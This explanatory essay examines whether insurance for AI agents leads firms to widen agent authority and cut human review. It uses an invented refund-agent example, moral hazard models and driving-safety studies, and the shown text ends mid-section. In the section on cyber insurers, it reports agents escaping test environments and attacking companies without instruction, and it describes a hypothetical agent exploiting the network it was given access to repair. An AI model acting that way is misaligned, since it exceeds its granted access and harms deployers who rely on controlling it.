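# Does insurance lead firms to give AI agents more authority, and can policy terms prevent it?

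## What insurance for AI agents covers, and what it means to delegate more

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks in other systems, such as sending messages, changing records, placing orders or moving money. When an agent makes a mistake, its deployer (the firm using it, as distinct from the company that built the model) can lose money or owe money to others. Some insurers now sell policies that cover part of these losses, while others have been rewriting their older policies to exclude them.

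Insurers have long worried that people who bear less of a loss do less to prevent it. This concern applies to AI agents because the deployer decides how much an agent may do alone and how closely staff check it, and can change both within hours. Nobody appears to have measured whether insured deployers let their agents do more, so any answer for now rests mostly on economic models and evidence from other kinds of insurance.

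### A retailer with a refund agent

In this invented example, an online retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order and decides whether to pay. It can pay up to $100 by itself, but staff must approve anything larger. The smaller refunds wait an hour before going out, and in that time staff check one in five and stop any that seem wrong. If the retailer then buys insurance that covers the agent's mistakes, will it raise the $100 limit or have staff check fewer refunds?

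Those are two separate decisions. *Authority* is what an agent may do, and how much money it may commit, without a person's approval. In this example, the agent may issue refunds of up to $100. *Human review* is a person's check of an agent's action before it takes effect. Here it includes both the spot checks in the queue and the approvals of refunds above $100. Delegating more means widening authority, reducing human review, or both.

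Suppose the retailer handles 1,000 refunds a week, of which 900 are $100 or less, 80 are between $100 and $500, and 20 are larger.

| What the retailer does | Agent's ceiling | Spot checks below the ceiling | Refunds a person sees each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | 1 in 5 | 280 |
| Widens authority | $500 | 1 in 5 | 216 |
| Cuts spot checks | $100 | 1 in 20 | 145 |
| Does both | $500 | 1 in 20 | 69 |

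If the retailer raises the agent's spending limit fivefold, its staff no longer see 64 refunds a week, all of them fairly large. Cutting the spot checks means they no longer see 135 small ones, and an insurer that asks only about the spending limit would notice no change. The retailer could also raise the limit and have staff review just as many refunds as before, if it spot-checked a little over a quarter of those below the new limit. Review can also weaken without any number in the table changing. For example, an employee who used to open the order history before approving a $300 refund may start approving after a glance.

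*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) makes much the same distinction for underwriters, listing the authority a firm has given its agent separately from the approvals the firm requires before the agent acts. The same model may be a modest risk as a constantly supervised drafting tool but a much greater one inside a payment system. Zhu bases this on reasoning about exposure, and public data on losses from agents are still too scarce to test it.

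### Moral hazard and what resembles it

The policy does not change how the agent behaves. If the agent wrongly refunds one order in two hundred before cover begins, it will keep doing so afterward, and the insurer will reimburse part of the loss. An insurer may require tests before it grants cover, and the retailer may fix faults that the tests find, but transferring the loss to the insurer does not itself fix any. If insurance increases losses, it does so by changing what people at the retailer do.

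*Moral hazard* is a fall in care that occurs because an insurer bears part of the loss. The retailer employs a reviewer to catch bad refunds. Once an insurer pays for most of the bad refunds, the reviewer's work saves the retailer less, and a manager may assign her to other work. Whether that makes financial sense depends on wages, error rates and the terms of the policy. The manager need not be acting in bad faith, and may never think about a claim but only notice that refund losses now have little effect on the budget.

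*Risk compensation* is broader than moral hazard. It means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected, whether or not the protection comes from insurance. For example, a retailer may raise its agent's ceiling simply because it has switched to a more accurate model. A firm that wrongly believes it is insured may also relax as much as one that is. Strictly, this is not moral hazard, because no insurer bears any of the firm's losses.

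*Adverse selection* is the tendency of those with higher risk to buy more insurance. For example, a second retailer might have let its agent pay out $500 unchecked since the first day, and bought cover because its finance director was nervous about this. A survey of the two retailers before the first one bought its policy would find that the insured firm had the looser agent, even though the policy caused none of the difference. Telling adverse selection apart from moral hazard requires comparing the same firm's behavior before and after it gets cover, or finding firms that got cover for reasons unrelated to their plans for the agent. The distinction matters to an underwriter because the remedies differ. Making the firm bear part of each loss gives it a reason to keep checking, but if the firm was always risky, the insurer needs to ask better questions before setting the price.

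Firms also delegate more for reasons that have nothing to do with insurance. Newsmax quoted Phil Dawson of Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, as saying that the whole purpose of advanced AI is largely to replace human help and oversight in decisions. If he is right, even uninsured firms will raise their agents' limits and check their work less, and insurance is responsible only for the additional delegation. Some of that addition may be welcome. A retailer that has staff approve every $5 refund for fear of one bad week is probably wasting their time, and insurance is meant to relieve that kind of fear. Extra delegation becomes a problem when it costs more in losses than it saves in wages and the deployer goes ahead because the insurer pays.

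### Silent cover

How much less careful the retailer can afford to be depends on which losses its policy covers. Some losses are of its own money, such as payments to customers who weren't entitled to them and the cost of finding out what went wrong. Others come from claims against it, for example by a customer whose address the agent sent to a stranger, or by customers who allege that the agent turned them down unfairly. A refund agent's everyday losses are of the retailer's own money, but much of the insurance available in 2026 covers only claims by others.

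Most firms with any cover for AI have it by accident, under older policies that neither name AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers and lawyers call this *silent cover*. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found silent cover in several types of policy, including cyber, crime and errors-and-omissions. Whether such a policy pays often depends on whether AI counts as the cause of the loss, as a tool somebody used, or as background.

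The retailer's general liability insurance pays for injury to people, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. A mistaken refund is none of these, so the retailer bears that loss whether or not the policy mentions AI. If a fraudster talked the agent into paying, the retailer might claim on its crime policy, but whether the insurer paid would depend on wording that nobody drafted with AI agents in mind.

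Errors-and-omissions insurance pays claims by clients over faulty professional work. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, an insurer may argue that relying on an AI system's output is not a professional service. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the UK law firm Stewarts, explains that such cover also generally requires a wrongful act by the insured firm itself. The claimant probably has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the harm, not just that the agent went rogue. This matters for moral hazard because a retailer that has cut its human review is easier to accuse of a wrongful act, so its policy is more likely to apply to claims that closer review would have prevented.

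Insurers themselves accept that silent cover can apply to some AI losses. Chubb's guide for buyers, *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, treats AI as multiplying risks that are already insured: a chatbot that leaks personal data is still a privacy incident, and a model that gives wrong advice may still produce an errors-and-omissions loss. Dawson described a commercial property firm that wanted its insurer to treat its AI agent as a regular employee under an existing policy, but had to take out a special policy instead.

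### Why cyber insurers began reviewing their wording

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, which draws on eight executives and on analysts, reports that several cyber insurers, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, were reviewing their policies in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. Nobody reported damage from those incidents, but they drew attention to an assumption in most cyber policies that a loss begins with a security event, such as an employee getting into files without permission or an attack that takes down a server. An agent can cause a loss while using access that the firm deliberately gave it. In Reuters' example, a company lets an agent into its network to repair weak points, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through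 the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. That loss involves no hacker and may not begin with unauthorised access.

The insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing language applies, and few were adding exclusions. QBE's position was that the cyber policy still pays if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some executives said targeted exclusions were under discussion. One would apply when the failure of a single model affects many insured firms at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not class as a cyber event. This could happen with the refund agent, which has permission to pay and could pay the wrong people without anyone having broken in. A retailer that relies on its cyber policy for such losses runs a considerable risk that they won't be covered.

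### Exclusions

In general liability insurance the movement has been towards taking AI out. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that a large share of American insurers use. Insurers asked it for a way to exclude generative AI, and it produced three optional endorsements, pages that an insurer can attach to a policy to change its terms, for use from January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* sets them out:

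- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from policies on products and completed work.

CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's one-page *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. An agent built on a language model seems to clearly meet this definition, even when the harm comes from what the agent did rather than what it wrote. The form makes no allowance for human review, so a deployer loses the same cover whether it checks every action or none.

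General liability insurance would not have paid for the refund agent's mistaken refunds even without these forms. The forms return to the retailer the risk of an injury or defamation claim that involves the agent. The "absolute" exclusions are broader. Berkley, an American insurer, has one that applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that it appears in errors-and-omissions, fiduciary, and directors' and officers' policies. Under such a clause, the retailer would bear the cost of its customers' claims as well as its own losses. Stewarts warns policyholders about broad causal language like this, because an insurer could invoke it wherever AI appears in the chain of events, even if the main cause of the loss was one the policy would otherwise cover.

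It is harder to say how far exclusions have spread. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Chubb, then, expects AI losses to fall under its cyber and errors-and-omissions policies while seeking to keep them out of general liability. The trade article *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes commercial insurers as moving from "discussing to implementing". The head of Testudo, a start-up, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the Verisk forms immediately, but Testudo sells the replacement cover. None of these sources counts the policies that contain an exclusion. In cyber insurance, Stewarts found late in 2026 that exclusions that would leave the victim of a rogue agent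 without cover were not yet common.

### Affirmative cover

*Affirmative cover* expressly names AI losses. Armilla sells it as a Lloyd's coverholder, which writes policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Its liability policy, launched with the insurer Chaucer, applies when an AI application fails to perform as intended. Armilla says the policy pays the resulting legal costs and liabilities. It says a later version, with limits of up to $25 million, covers financial loss to third parties from hallucination, inaccuracy, measurable underperformance or drift (the decay of a model's accuracy as the world changes from what was in its training data). The two companies also offer an arrangement in which Chaucer's cyber and technology policies cover breaches and outages, while a separate AI policy covers an agent's actions where no cyber event has occurred. This closes much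 of the gap that worried the cyber insurers in August, but only for liability. Going by these descriptions, the retailer would still bear the loss if the agent wrongly paid a refund out of the retailer's own account.

Munich Re, a reinsurer that also insures firms directly, has covered model drift since 2018 and sells to companies that build AI and companies that use it. A spokesman said its policy for model errors has a limit of $50 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Leung and colleagues describe the product as a performance guarantee. If a guarantee pays only when a model does worse than an agreed standard, the firm bears the losses from errors that the standard allows. HSB, part of the Munich Re group, insures small and midsize businesses against lawsuits over their use of AI, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance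 for Small to Midsized Businesses*.

Cowbell's new policy covers more of the deployer's own losses. From 1 January 2027, the American cyber insurer will offer small and medium-sized firms in the United States a standalone policy for AI agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy can pay claims by others and the firm's own costs of investigating an incident, correcting what the agent sent out, and meeting runaway usage charges. It can also cover money the firm fails to recover after manipulation of the agent, a failure of controls, or an action the agent took without approval. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports an example from Cowbell that closely resembles the refund agent. An accounts-payable agent misreads which invoices have approval and releases payments without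 human sign-off, including some duplicates and some for cancelled orders. A supplier then goes into liquidation, and the firm cannot recover part of the money.

Even here, the retailer would bear whatever falls below the deductible (the first part of each loss, which the insured firm pays itself) or above the limit. It is less clear whether the policy would cover the $60 refund that the agent had full authority to make and simply got wrong, with no trickery and no broken control. Cowbell's definition of an incident includes inaccurate output, but the description of lost funds does not clearly include an ordinary bad decision, so the answer depends on the contract. The same caution applies to every product in this part of the market. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, and they treat their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound.

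According to PYMNTS, standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Brokers who complain of too little capacity are thinking of the big AI developers, whose liabilities could reach tens of billions of dollars. A retailer worried about refunds could find a large enough limit, but would have difficulty finding a policy that covers the right kind of loss.

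### What the retailer believes about its cover

A retailer that knows its insurers have excluded AI bears all of its agent's losses, so insurance gives it no reason to be less careful. A retailer that is unsure whether it is covered has some reason to be less careful, but less than one with a clear promise of payment, because its insurer might refuse to pay.

Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* points out that a business may assume it has cover and learn otherwise when it claims, or may assume it has none and never make a claim to which it was entitled. Erin Kenneally thinks the first mistake is common, though she has an interest in the matter because her company supplies underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), she says that most companies have not bought AI policies, and the article adds that many have lost AI cover anyway,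 often without knowing it. A retailer in that position might raise its agent's ceiling because it is relying on a policy that will pay nothing. To find out whether cover changes behaviour, an underwriter or researcher therefore has to read the policy and also ask the people who set the ceiling what they believe about their insurance.

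## Working out whether cover makes less human review worthwhile

Even if the retailer knows exactly what its insurer will pay, it still has to decide whether staff should keep checking the agent's refunds. That depends on what a check costs, how much loss it prevents, and how much of that loss the retailer would bear itself. Insurance directly changes only the last of these, but that can be enough to make the retailer drop a check that prevents more loss than it costs.

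### The refund agent with and without cover

Say the retailer also sells lamps to hotels by the hundred, and its agent handles the hotels' refunds, which are $8,000 each. (All figures for the retailer are invented.) If nobody checks these refunds, one in 2,000 goes to a customer who had no right to it, and the retailer never gets the money back. A check takes an employee a few minutes, costs $2, and catches three in four of the bad refunds.

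Without human review, the retailer loses an average of $4 per refund. Review stops three quarters of the bad refunds, which cuts the average loss to $1. It therefore saves $3 per refund and costs $2, so an uninsured retailer should keep it.

Now the retailer buys a policy that reimburses half of every such loss. The premium is flat, meaning it does not change with the authority or review the retailer chooses. Review still prevents $3 of loss per refund, but half of that saving now goes to the insurer, so the retailer would be spending $2 to save itself $1.50. Few policies on sale in 2026 would pay for this kind of loss, but the arithmetic is the same for claims that others make against the retailer.

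| Average per refund | Cost of review | Retailer's share of losses | Retailer's total before premium | Insurer's share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, reviewed | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 | none |
| Uninsured, not reviewed | none | $4.00 | $4.00 | none |
| Half insured, reviewed | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Half insured, not reviewed | none | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

If the retailer stops checking, it saves 50 cents per refund and the insurer pays $1.50 more. Total losses rise from $1 to $4 per refund.

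To apply the same reasoning to other agents, write:

- *c* for the cost of reviewing one action
- *p* for the chance that an unreviewed action fails
- *L* for the loss when it does
- *q* for the share of failures that review catches
- *s* for the share of each loss that the insurer pays

An unreviewed action loses *p* × *L* on average, and a reviewed one loses (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*, so review prevents a loss of *q* × *p* × *L*. The deployer would have borne only 1 − *s* of that. The premium is the same either way and drops out of the comparison, so review is worth it to the deployer only if

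*c* < *q* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *s*)

For the hotel refunds, the right-hand side is $3 × (1 − *s*), which falls to $2 when the insurer pays a third of each loss. The retailer would keep its review under a policy that paid 30%, but end it under one that paid 35%. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988), a paper on the theory of insurance markets, shows more generally that an insured person's effort can jump as the terms of the policy change, and need not always move in the same direction. A researcher who compared retailers with 10% and 30% cover might find no difference and wrongly conclude that cover has no effect.

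Half cover also changes nothing for many firms. If a check cost $1, the retailer would keep it even with half its losses insured. If a check cost $4, the retailer would not have checked even without insurance. Only a firm whose checks cost between $1.50 and $3 would stop checking because of the cover. We should therefore expect cover to reduce review mostly at firms where review was only just worthwhile before they bought it.

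The retailer ends up worse off. An insurer that expected the checks to continue could break even by charging 50 cents per refund, but would pay out $2 once the retailer stopped checking. After learning this from its claims, the insurer would charge at least $2. The retailer would then spend at least $4 per refund, half on premiums and half on its own losses, when it could have spent $3 by staying uninsured and checking. It would like to promise to keep checking in return for a lower premium, but once it has paid the premium, it gains 50 cents per refund by breaking the promise. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* points out that when a firm prevents a covered loss after paying its premium, the insurer gains. This gives insurers a reason to require their customers to take care.

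### A higher ceiling

Real refunds vary in size, and the retailer will probably let the agent pay small ones alone while staff check large ones. Under the formula, checking becomes worthwhile when a refund reaches *c* divided by *q* × *p* × (1 − *s*), which is about $5,333 for an uninsured retailer and about $10,667 for one with half its losses insured. A retailer that set its agent's ceiling this way would double the agent's authority when it bought the policy, and might well see this as streamlining rather than taking more risk.

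The ceiling rises faster as cover becomes more generous. The ceiling is about $21,333 if the insurer pays 75% of each loss and about $53,333 if it pays 90%. With full cover and a flat premium, no refund is large enough to be worth checking.

A better agent has the same effect on the ceiling. If the retailer switched to a model that made half as many mistakes, its ceiling would rise to $10,667 without any insurance. Raising it would be sensible, because an unreviewed $8,000 refund would then lose only $2 on average, and a check would prevent only $1.50 of that loss. An underwriter who saw only that the ceiling had doubled could not tell whether the firm had become less careful or its agent had improved.

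Economists distinguish how much of a risky activity someone does from how carefully they do it, such as how many miles they drive and how cautiously they drive them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers often find care harder to assess. That seems likely with AI agents too, since an insurer can inspect a spending limit more easily than a reviewer's attention.

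### Three routes from cover to delegation

The calculation so far describes *loss shifting*, in which the deployer checks less because the insurer bears some of the cost of mistakes. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo mostly about AI developers, argues that loss shifting can also influence what a company builds. A company that bears less of the losses may release models with greater autonomy or put them into riskier settings. It may also move its effort towards controls that are easy to display but do less to prevent harm. For the retailer, that could mean a reviewer who approves every large refund within seconds. The memo argues from incentives and gives no data on insured AI companies to confirm these effects.

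Insurance can also lead to delegation through *reassurance*, when managers take an insurer's willingness to cover the agent as proof that the agent is safe and lower their estimate of *p*. If the retailer's managers come to believe that one refund in 4,000 goes wrong instead of one in 2,000, they will think that a check on an $8,000 refund saves $1.50, and drop it, even if the policy would never pay for a bad refund. Whether they are right to be reassured depends on what the insurer did before accepting them. Its acceptance is real evidence if it tested the agent on thousands of past orders, but very weak evidence if it asked for the firm's revenue and a completed questionnaire. The memo similarly argues that when companies advertise their insurance as evidence of safety, favorable terms certify safe practices only if the insurer examines and monitors those practices.

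The remaining route is *access*. A hotel chain might refuse to let a supplier's agent into its purchasing system unless the supplier has insurance, or the retailer's own board might refuse to approve the agent without it. Buying the policy then gives the agent authority where it had none. The formula is of little use here, because it compares more and less review of an agent that is already running. A firm that buys insurance for access may review its agent closely because the insurer or the customer insists on it, but it still delegates more than it would have without the policy.

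These routes call for different remedies. The insurer can weaken loss shifting by leaving more of each loss with the retailer. This does much less to counter reassurance, since managers who think the agent never fails will not worry about their share of its failures. It does not address access unless it makes the policy too poor to satisfy the customer. Loss shifting has the best-developed theory of the three, but that doesn't make it the most important among firms that use AI agents.

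### Zhang and Zhu's model of cyber insurance

The review formula treats the risk from each action as independent. But one incident can make the next more likely, for example if an intruder stays in the network or a faulty agent keeps running. In *Optimal Cyber-Insurance Contract Design for Dynamic Risk Management and Mitigation*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) model cyber insurance in a way that allows for this.

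In the simplest version of the model, a firm is in either a good state or a bad state, and its losses in each period are higher in the bad state. In both states, the firm chooses between strong protection, which costs more, and weak protection. Strong protection makes the firm less likely to fall into the bad state and more likely to get out of it. The insurer pays a fixed share of all losses in return for an upfront premium, and cannot see which protection the firm chooses. The firm tries to minimize the average total of its uninsured losses and protection costs over time, giving later costs somewhat less weight.

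In this model, as in the review formula, the benefit of strong protection is multiplied by one minus the insured share. As cover grows, the firm therefore never strengthens its protection, and at certain levels of cover it switches to weaker protection. After the first switch, it suffers higher losses than it would without insurance. Economists call this the Peltzman effect.

Zhang and Zhu illustrate the model with invented numbers. The bad state costs 10 per period, strong protection costs 1, and weak protection is free. Strong protection cuts the chance of falling from the good state into the bad one from 50% to 20%, and raises the chance of recovering from the bad state from 50% to 60%. The firm uses strong protection in both states until cover reaches about 9%. Above that, it switches to weak protection in the bad state. By their formula, it gives up strong protection altogether once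 cover reaches about 63%. Expected losses over time, before any insurance payment, are then about 45, compared with 25 at intermediate levels of cover and 22 at low ones.

The 9% threshold depends on the numbers chosen for the example. Strong protection in the bad state raised the chance of recovery by only ten percentage points, so it was barely worthwhile even without insurance, and a little cover was enough to make the firm drop it. In another of the paper's cases, the firm uses weak protection from the start and cover makes no difference. Notably, though, the firm in this example cuts care after an incident first. The memo on AI liability insurance raises a similar worry, that an insured company may be slower to fix or withdraw a system that has already caused harm. For the retailer, this would mean leaving the agent running while somebody looks into a strange batch of refunds.

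Insurance does not always lead firms to run higher risks. In the model, the insurer cannot see the firm's protection but knows everything else, including what protection costs and how well it works, so it can predict how much cover would make the firm careless. The firm will pay no more for a policy than the policy saves it, and if it had that much cover, this would be too little to pay for the additional losses. The insurer would lose money, so it sells only as much cover as leaves the firm's behavior unchanged. Zhang and Zhu found the same pattern when they simulated a firm with four states and three levels of protection. If insurers understood AI agents this well, firms with insurance would be no more careless than firms without it. But an insurer that has few past losses to learn from, and does not know how many bad refunds a reviewer catches, could easily sell too much cover without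 realizing it.

### When the insurer can see how careful the firm is

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) whether liability insurance defeats the purpose of making people pay for the harm they cause. In one example, a precaution costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. It reduces liability by $3,000 on average, so it's worth taking.

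If the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution, it can charge $7,000 for full cover with the precaution and $10,000 without it. The firm then spends $1,000 on the precaution to save $3,000 in premium. Without insurance, it would have spent the same $1,000 to save $3,000 in expected liability, so full cover leaves it just as careful. The insurer can create the same incentive without monitoring the firm all year if it can establish after an accident whether the firm took the precaution, and refuse to pay if it did not.

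The same is true of the hotel refunds. Suppose the retailer insures its entire loss, and the insurer charges $1 per refund if staff check and $4 if they don't. Checking then costs the retailer $3, including the premium, and not checking costs $4, so the retailer keeps its reviewer even though the policy would repay all the agent's losses. Insurance therefore need not weaken care, but it does when the premium is the same whether or not the firm takes care. The harder problems are how to design a premium for AI agents that does depend on care, and whether an insurer can trust what it is told about those agents.

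When the insurer cannot observe care, Shavell expects firms to buy only partial cover. A firm with full cover would skip the precaution and pay a premium of $10,000. If it insured only $60,000 of the $100,000, the precaution would reduce the expected loss on its own $40,000 share by $1,200, which is more than the precaution costs. The insurer could then charge $4,200, because it would know that the firm had a reason to be careful. Shavell calculates that a moderately risk-averse buyer with $150,000 would prefer this policy to full cover, despite the remaining risk. The policy keeps the buyer careful without anyone checking, although in other cases a buyer may dislike risk too much to bear the share of the loss that this would require.

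Shavell concludes that selling liability insurance is generally good for society, a result he first proved in *On Liability and Insurance* (1982). But the argument assumes that injured people always sue, that the firm can pay, that insurers charge each policyholder a fair price for the risk, and that the policyholder can control how much care is taken. Any of these assumptions may fail with AI agents. For example, a customer whose refund an agent wrongly denies may decide that $60 isn't worth suing over, in which case neither the retailer nor its insurer would pay for the mistake.

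### Losses that no insurer pays

Even a generous policy leaves some losses with the retailer. Staff have to trace the missing payment and explain it to auditors, customers may leave, and the insurer may charge more next year. Suppose these effects cost the retailer another $1,500 for each bad hotel refund. With half of the $8,000 insured, a failure would still cost it $5,500, and a check would save it about $2.06 on average. That is slightly more than the check costs, so the retailer would keep its review. Losses above the policy's limit also give it a reason to keep reviewing, because it bears them in full.

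Trout argues that for accidents involving a company's products, and for small risks generally, market forces add to the legal pressure on firms to be careful. This market pressure seems likely to keep insured retailers careful about some of their agents' mistakes, depending on who suffers from them. A customer whose address the agent sends to a stranger may complain in public and never return. But a customer who receives $8,000 by mistake has no reason to complain. The insurer's share of the loss therefore matters most for overpayments, because the retailer won't face customer complaints that push it to prevent them.

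### Firms that fear a large loss

The formula assumes that the retailer cares only about average costs. Trout considers this typical of firms, and it reasonably describes a large company that can absorb many bad refunds. Such a company has little need to pay an insurer to bear its risks. It may still buy insurance for help handling claims, or because a customer requires it.

A small retailer who has put her savings into the business may be much more afraid of losing $8,000. She is more likely to want cover, and to want so much that she has no reason left to check refunds. *Mitigating Moral Hazard in Cyber Insurance Using Risk Preference Design* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) describes the standard result that an insurer loses more from being unable to see what its customers do if they are risk-averse. If customers are indifferent to risk, the insurer loses nothing, because it can leave all the risk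 with them and they won't mind.

An actual company that is indifferent to risk may still become less careful after buying a policy. It may have bought the policy because a customer demanded it or because the insurer priced it too low. Either way, insurance covers a share of its losses, so it has the same reason as any other insured company to check less.

### Who at the retailer bears the loss

At a retailer, the finance director may buy the insurance while the head of customer service decides how many refunds to check. If bad refunds come out of the customer service budget and insurance payouts go to head office, the head of customer service has as much reason to check as before, and may never learn that the retailer is insured. If head office has always absorbed bad refunds, she had no financial reason to check them even without insurance, so buying it changes nothing. Cover should have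 its greatest effect where the same person sees both the cost of review and the net loss after insurance, which may be more common in small firms.

Even a manager who wants careful review may not get it. Shavell notes that firms that try to be careful still incur liability, partly because they cannot fully control their employees. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct refunds in a row may stop checking them, whether or not the firm is insured.

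### Firms that were careless already

So far the uninsured retailer has been careful enough. But a small firm may have little reason to prevent a very large loss, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose each action an agent takes has a one-in-a-million chance of causing other people a $5 million loss, and a $2 check would again catch three quarters of these failures. The check prevents $3.75 of harm on average, so it's worth doing. But it saves a firm with only $500,000 in assets less than 40 cents on average, so the firm will skip it even without insurance.

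Insurance could make this firm more careful. An insurer that paid the full $5 million and could see whether staff checked would need to charge at least $1.25 per action with review and $5 without it, so the firm would save money by reviewing. The firm would be unlikely to buy such a policy by choice, because its own expected loss without insurance is only 50 cents per action. A law, or a customer who wouldn't let the agent in without the policy, would have to require it. Shavell therefore thinks that compulsory insurance may improve care when insurers can monitor their customers, and that forbidding insurance may improve it when they can't.

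Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the question, says firms may also be too careless before they buy cover because they are overconfident or racing competitors to market. In his framework, insurance reduces harm overall if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. He thinks this is most likely with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, and much less likely with small losses and product accidents. On that view, insurance is unlikely to make a refund agent safer, but it may be more likely to do so for an agent that controls industrial equipment.

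### When more delegation is worth having

Insurance can also correct the opposite mistake of reviewing too much. Suppose the retailer's owner is so afraid of a bad refund that she has staff check everything above $1,000. A check on a $3,000 refund costs $2 and prevents about $1.13 of loss, so the retailer wastes about 87 cents each time. If insurance makes her confident enough to let the agent pay such refunds alone, total losses from bad refunds will rise by less than the retailer saves in wages.

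Acquatella and Marone (2025), in *The Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard*, make a related distinction for health insurance. People with insurance use more health care, and economists have usually treated the extra use as waste. But an uninsured cancer patient might choose a $50,000 treatment over a better one that costs $500,000 because she doesn't have the money. Acquatella and Marone count the extra spending as efficient if she would also have bought the better treatment had fairly priced insurance paid her in cash. Only spending beyond what she would have chosen with the cash is overuse. In their simulation, which uses earlier estimates of patients' preferences, the benefits of changes in behavior made up about 10% of the value of a full insurance plan, while the social cost of overuse was only about 5%. Those percentages don't carry over to AI agents, but we can similarly ask what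 the deployer would do if it did not fear a ruinous loss but still had to pay the full average cost of every mistake.

For this retailer, it would let the agent pay refunds of up to $5,333 alone. Raising the ceiling from $1,000 to $5,333 is efficient delegation, because it saves more in review than it adds in losses. Raising it further, to the $10,667 that half cover makes attractive, is harmful delegation. The same policy could easily cause both. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 refunds in a year spread evenly between $1,000 and $5,333, and 200 spread evenly between $5,333 and $10,667. If the owner stops checking all of them, the retailer and its insurer together gain about $810 on the smaller refunds and lose $200 on the larger ones. Their net gain is about $610, but it would be about $810 if staff kept checking the larger refunds.

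If an agent can hurt other people, the calculation has to include harm that nobody claims for, so the efficient ceiling would be lower than one based on the retailer's own books. An insurer cannot tell from claims alone which kind of delegation has occurred. In this example, it pays half of the rise in expected losses, which is about $1,790 a year, but has no record of the $2,400 saved on review.

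## Using the evidence from drivers, banks and insured firms

The refund arithmetic implies that some firms will check less once an insurer pays part of their losses. Economists have studied this behavior most closely in drivers, because states have changed their insurance laws at different times and insurers keep records of accidents. But careless drivers risk injuring themselves, whereas a retailer's staff face no physical danger when its AI agent issues a wrong refund. The driving studies are therefore most useful for identifying the conditions under which insurance reduces care, and which of those conditions apply to firms that deploy AI agents.

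### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windshields and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The rules were meant to reduce deaths and serious injuries, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of whether they had. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

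Peltzman reasoned that drivers will drive faster if a crash is less likely to kill them. The rules might then protect people inside cars while more pedestrians and cyclists die. Peltzman's monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) makes a weaker claim, that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". This could be true even if the rules saved many lives, because drivers could take somewhat more risk and still be safer overall.

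According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman compared trends in published death figures with economic and other variables. If safer cars made their drivers reckless, those cars should have hit more people than cars without the safety features, but national totals don't show which cars hit the pedestrians. Robertson later examined 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, adjusting for their type and age. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) reports that the safety standards were associated with far fewer deaths of car occupants per mile driven, and with somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists. People who choose newer cars may also drive differently, but these results still count against the claim that making drivers safer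 put pedestrians in more danger.

Peltzman's study is about risk compensation, not moral hazard, because a padded dashboard reduces the harm from a crash without shifting any of the cost to an insurer. The nearest equivalent for the retailer is a tool that lets staff reverse a bad refund within a day. Such a tool might well lead the retailer to raise the agent's ceiling, but we could infer little from that about what the retailer would do if bad refunds cost just as much and someone else paid for them.

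### Seat belts as a better test

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested Peltzman's idea with data on seat belt use in each American state from 1983 to 1997. New York passed the first law requiring belts in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had one by 1997. A belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths among people outside cars should rise as more drivers buckle up.

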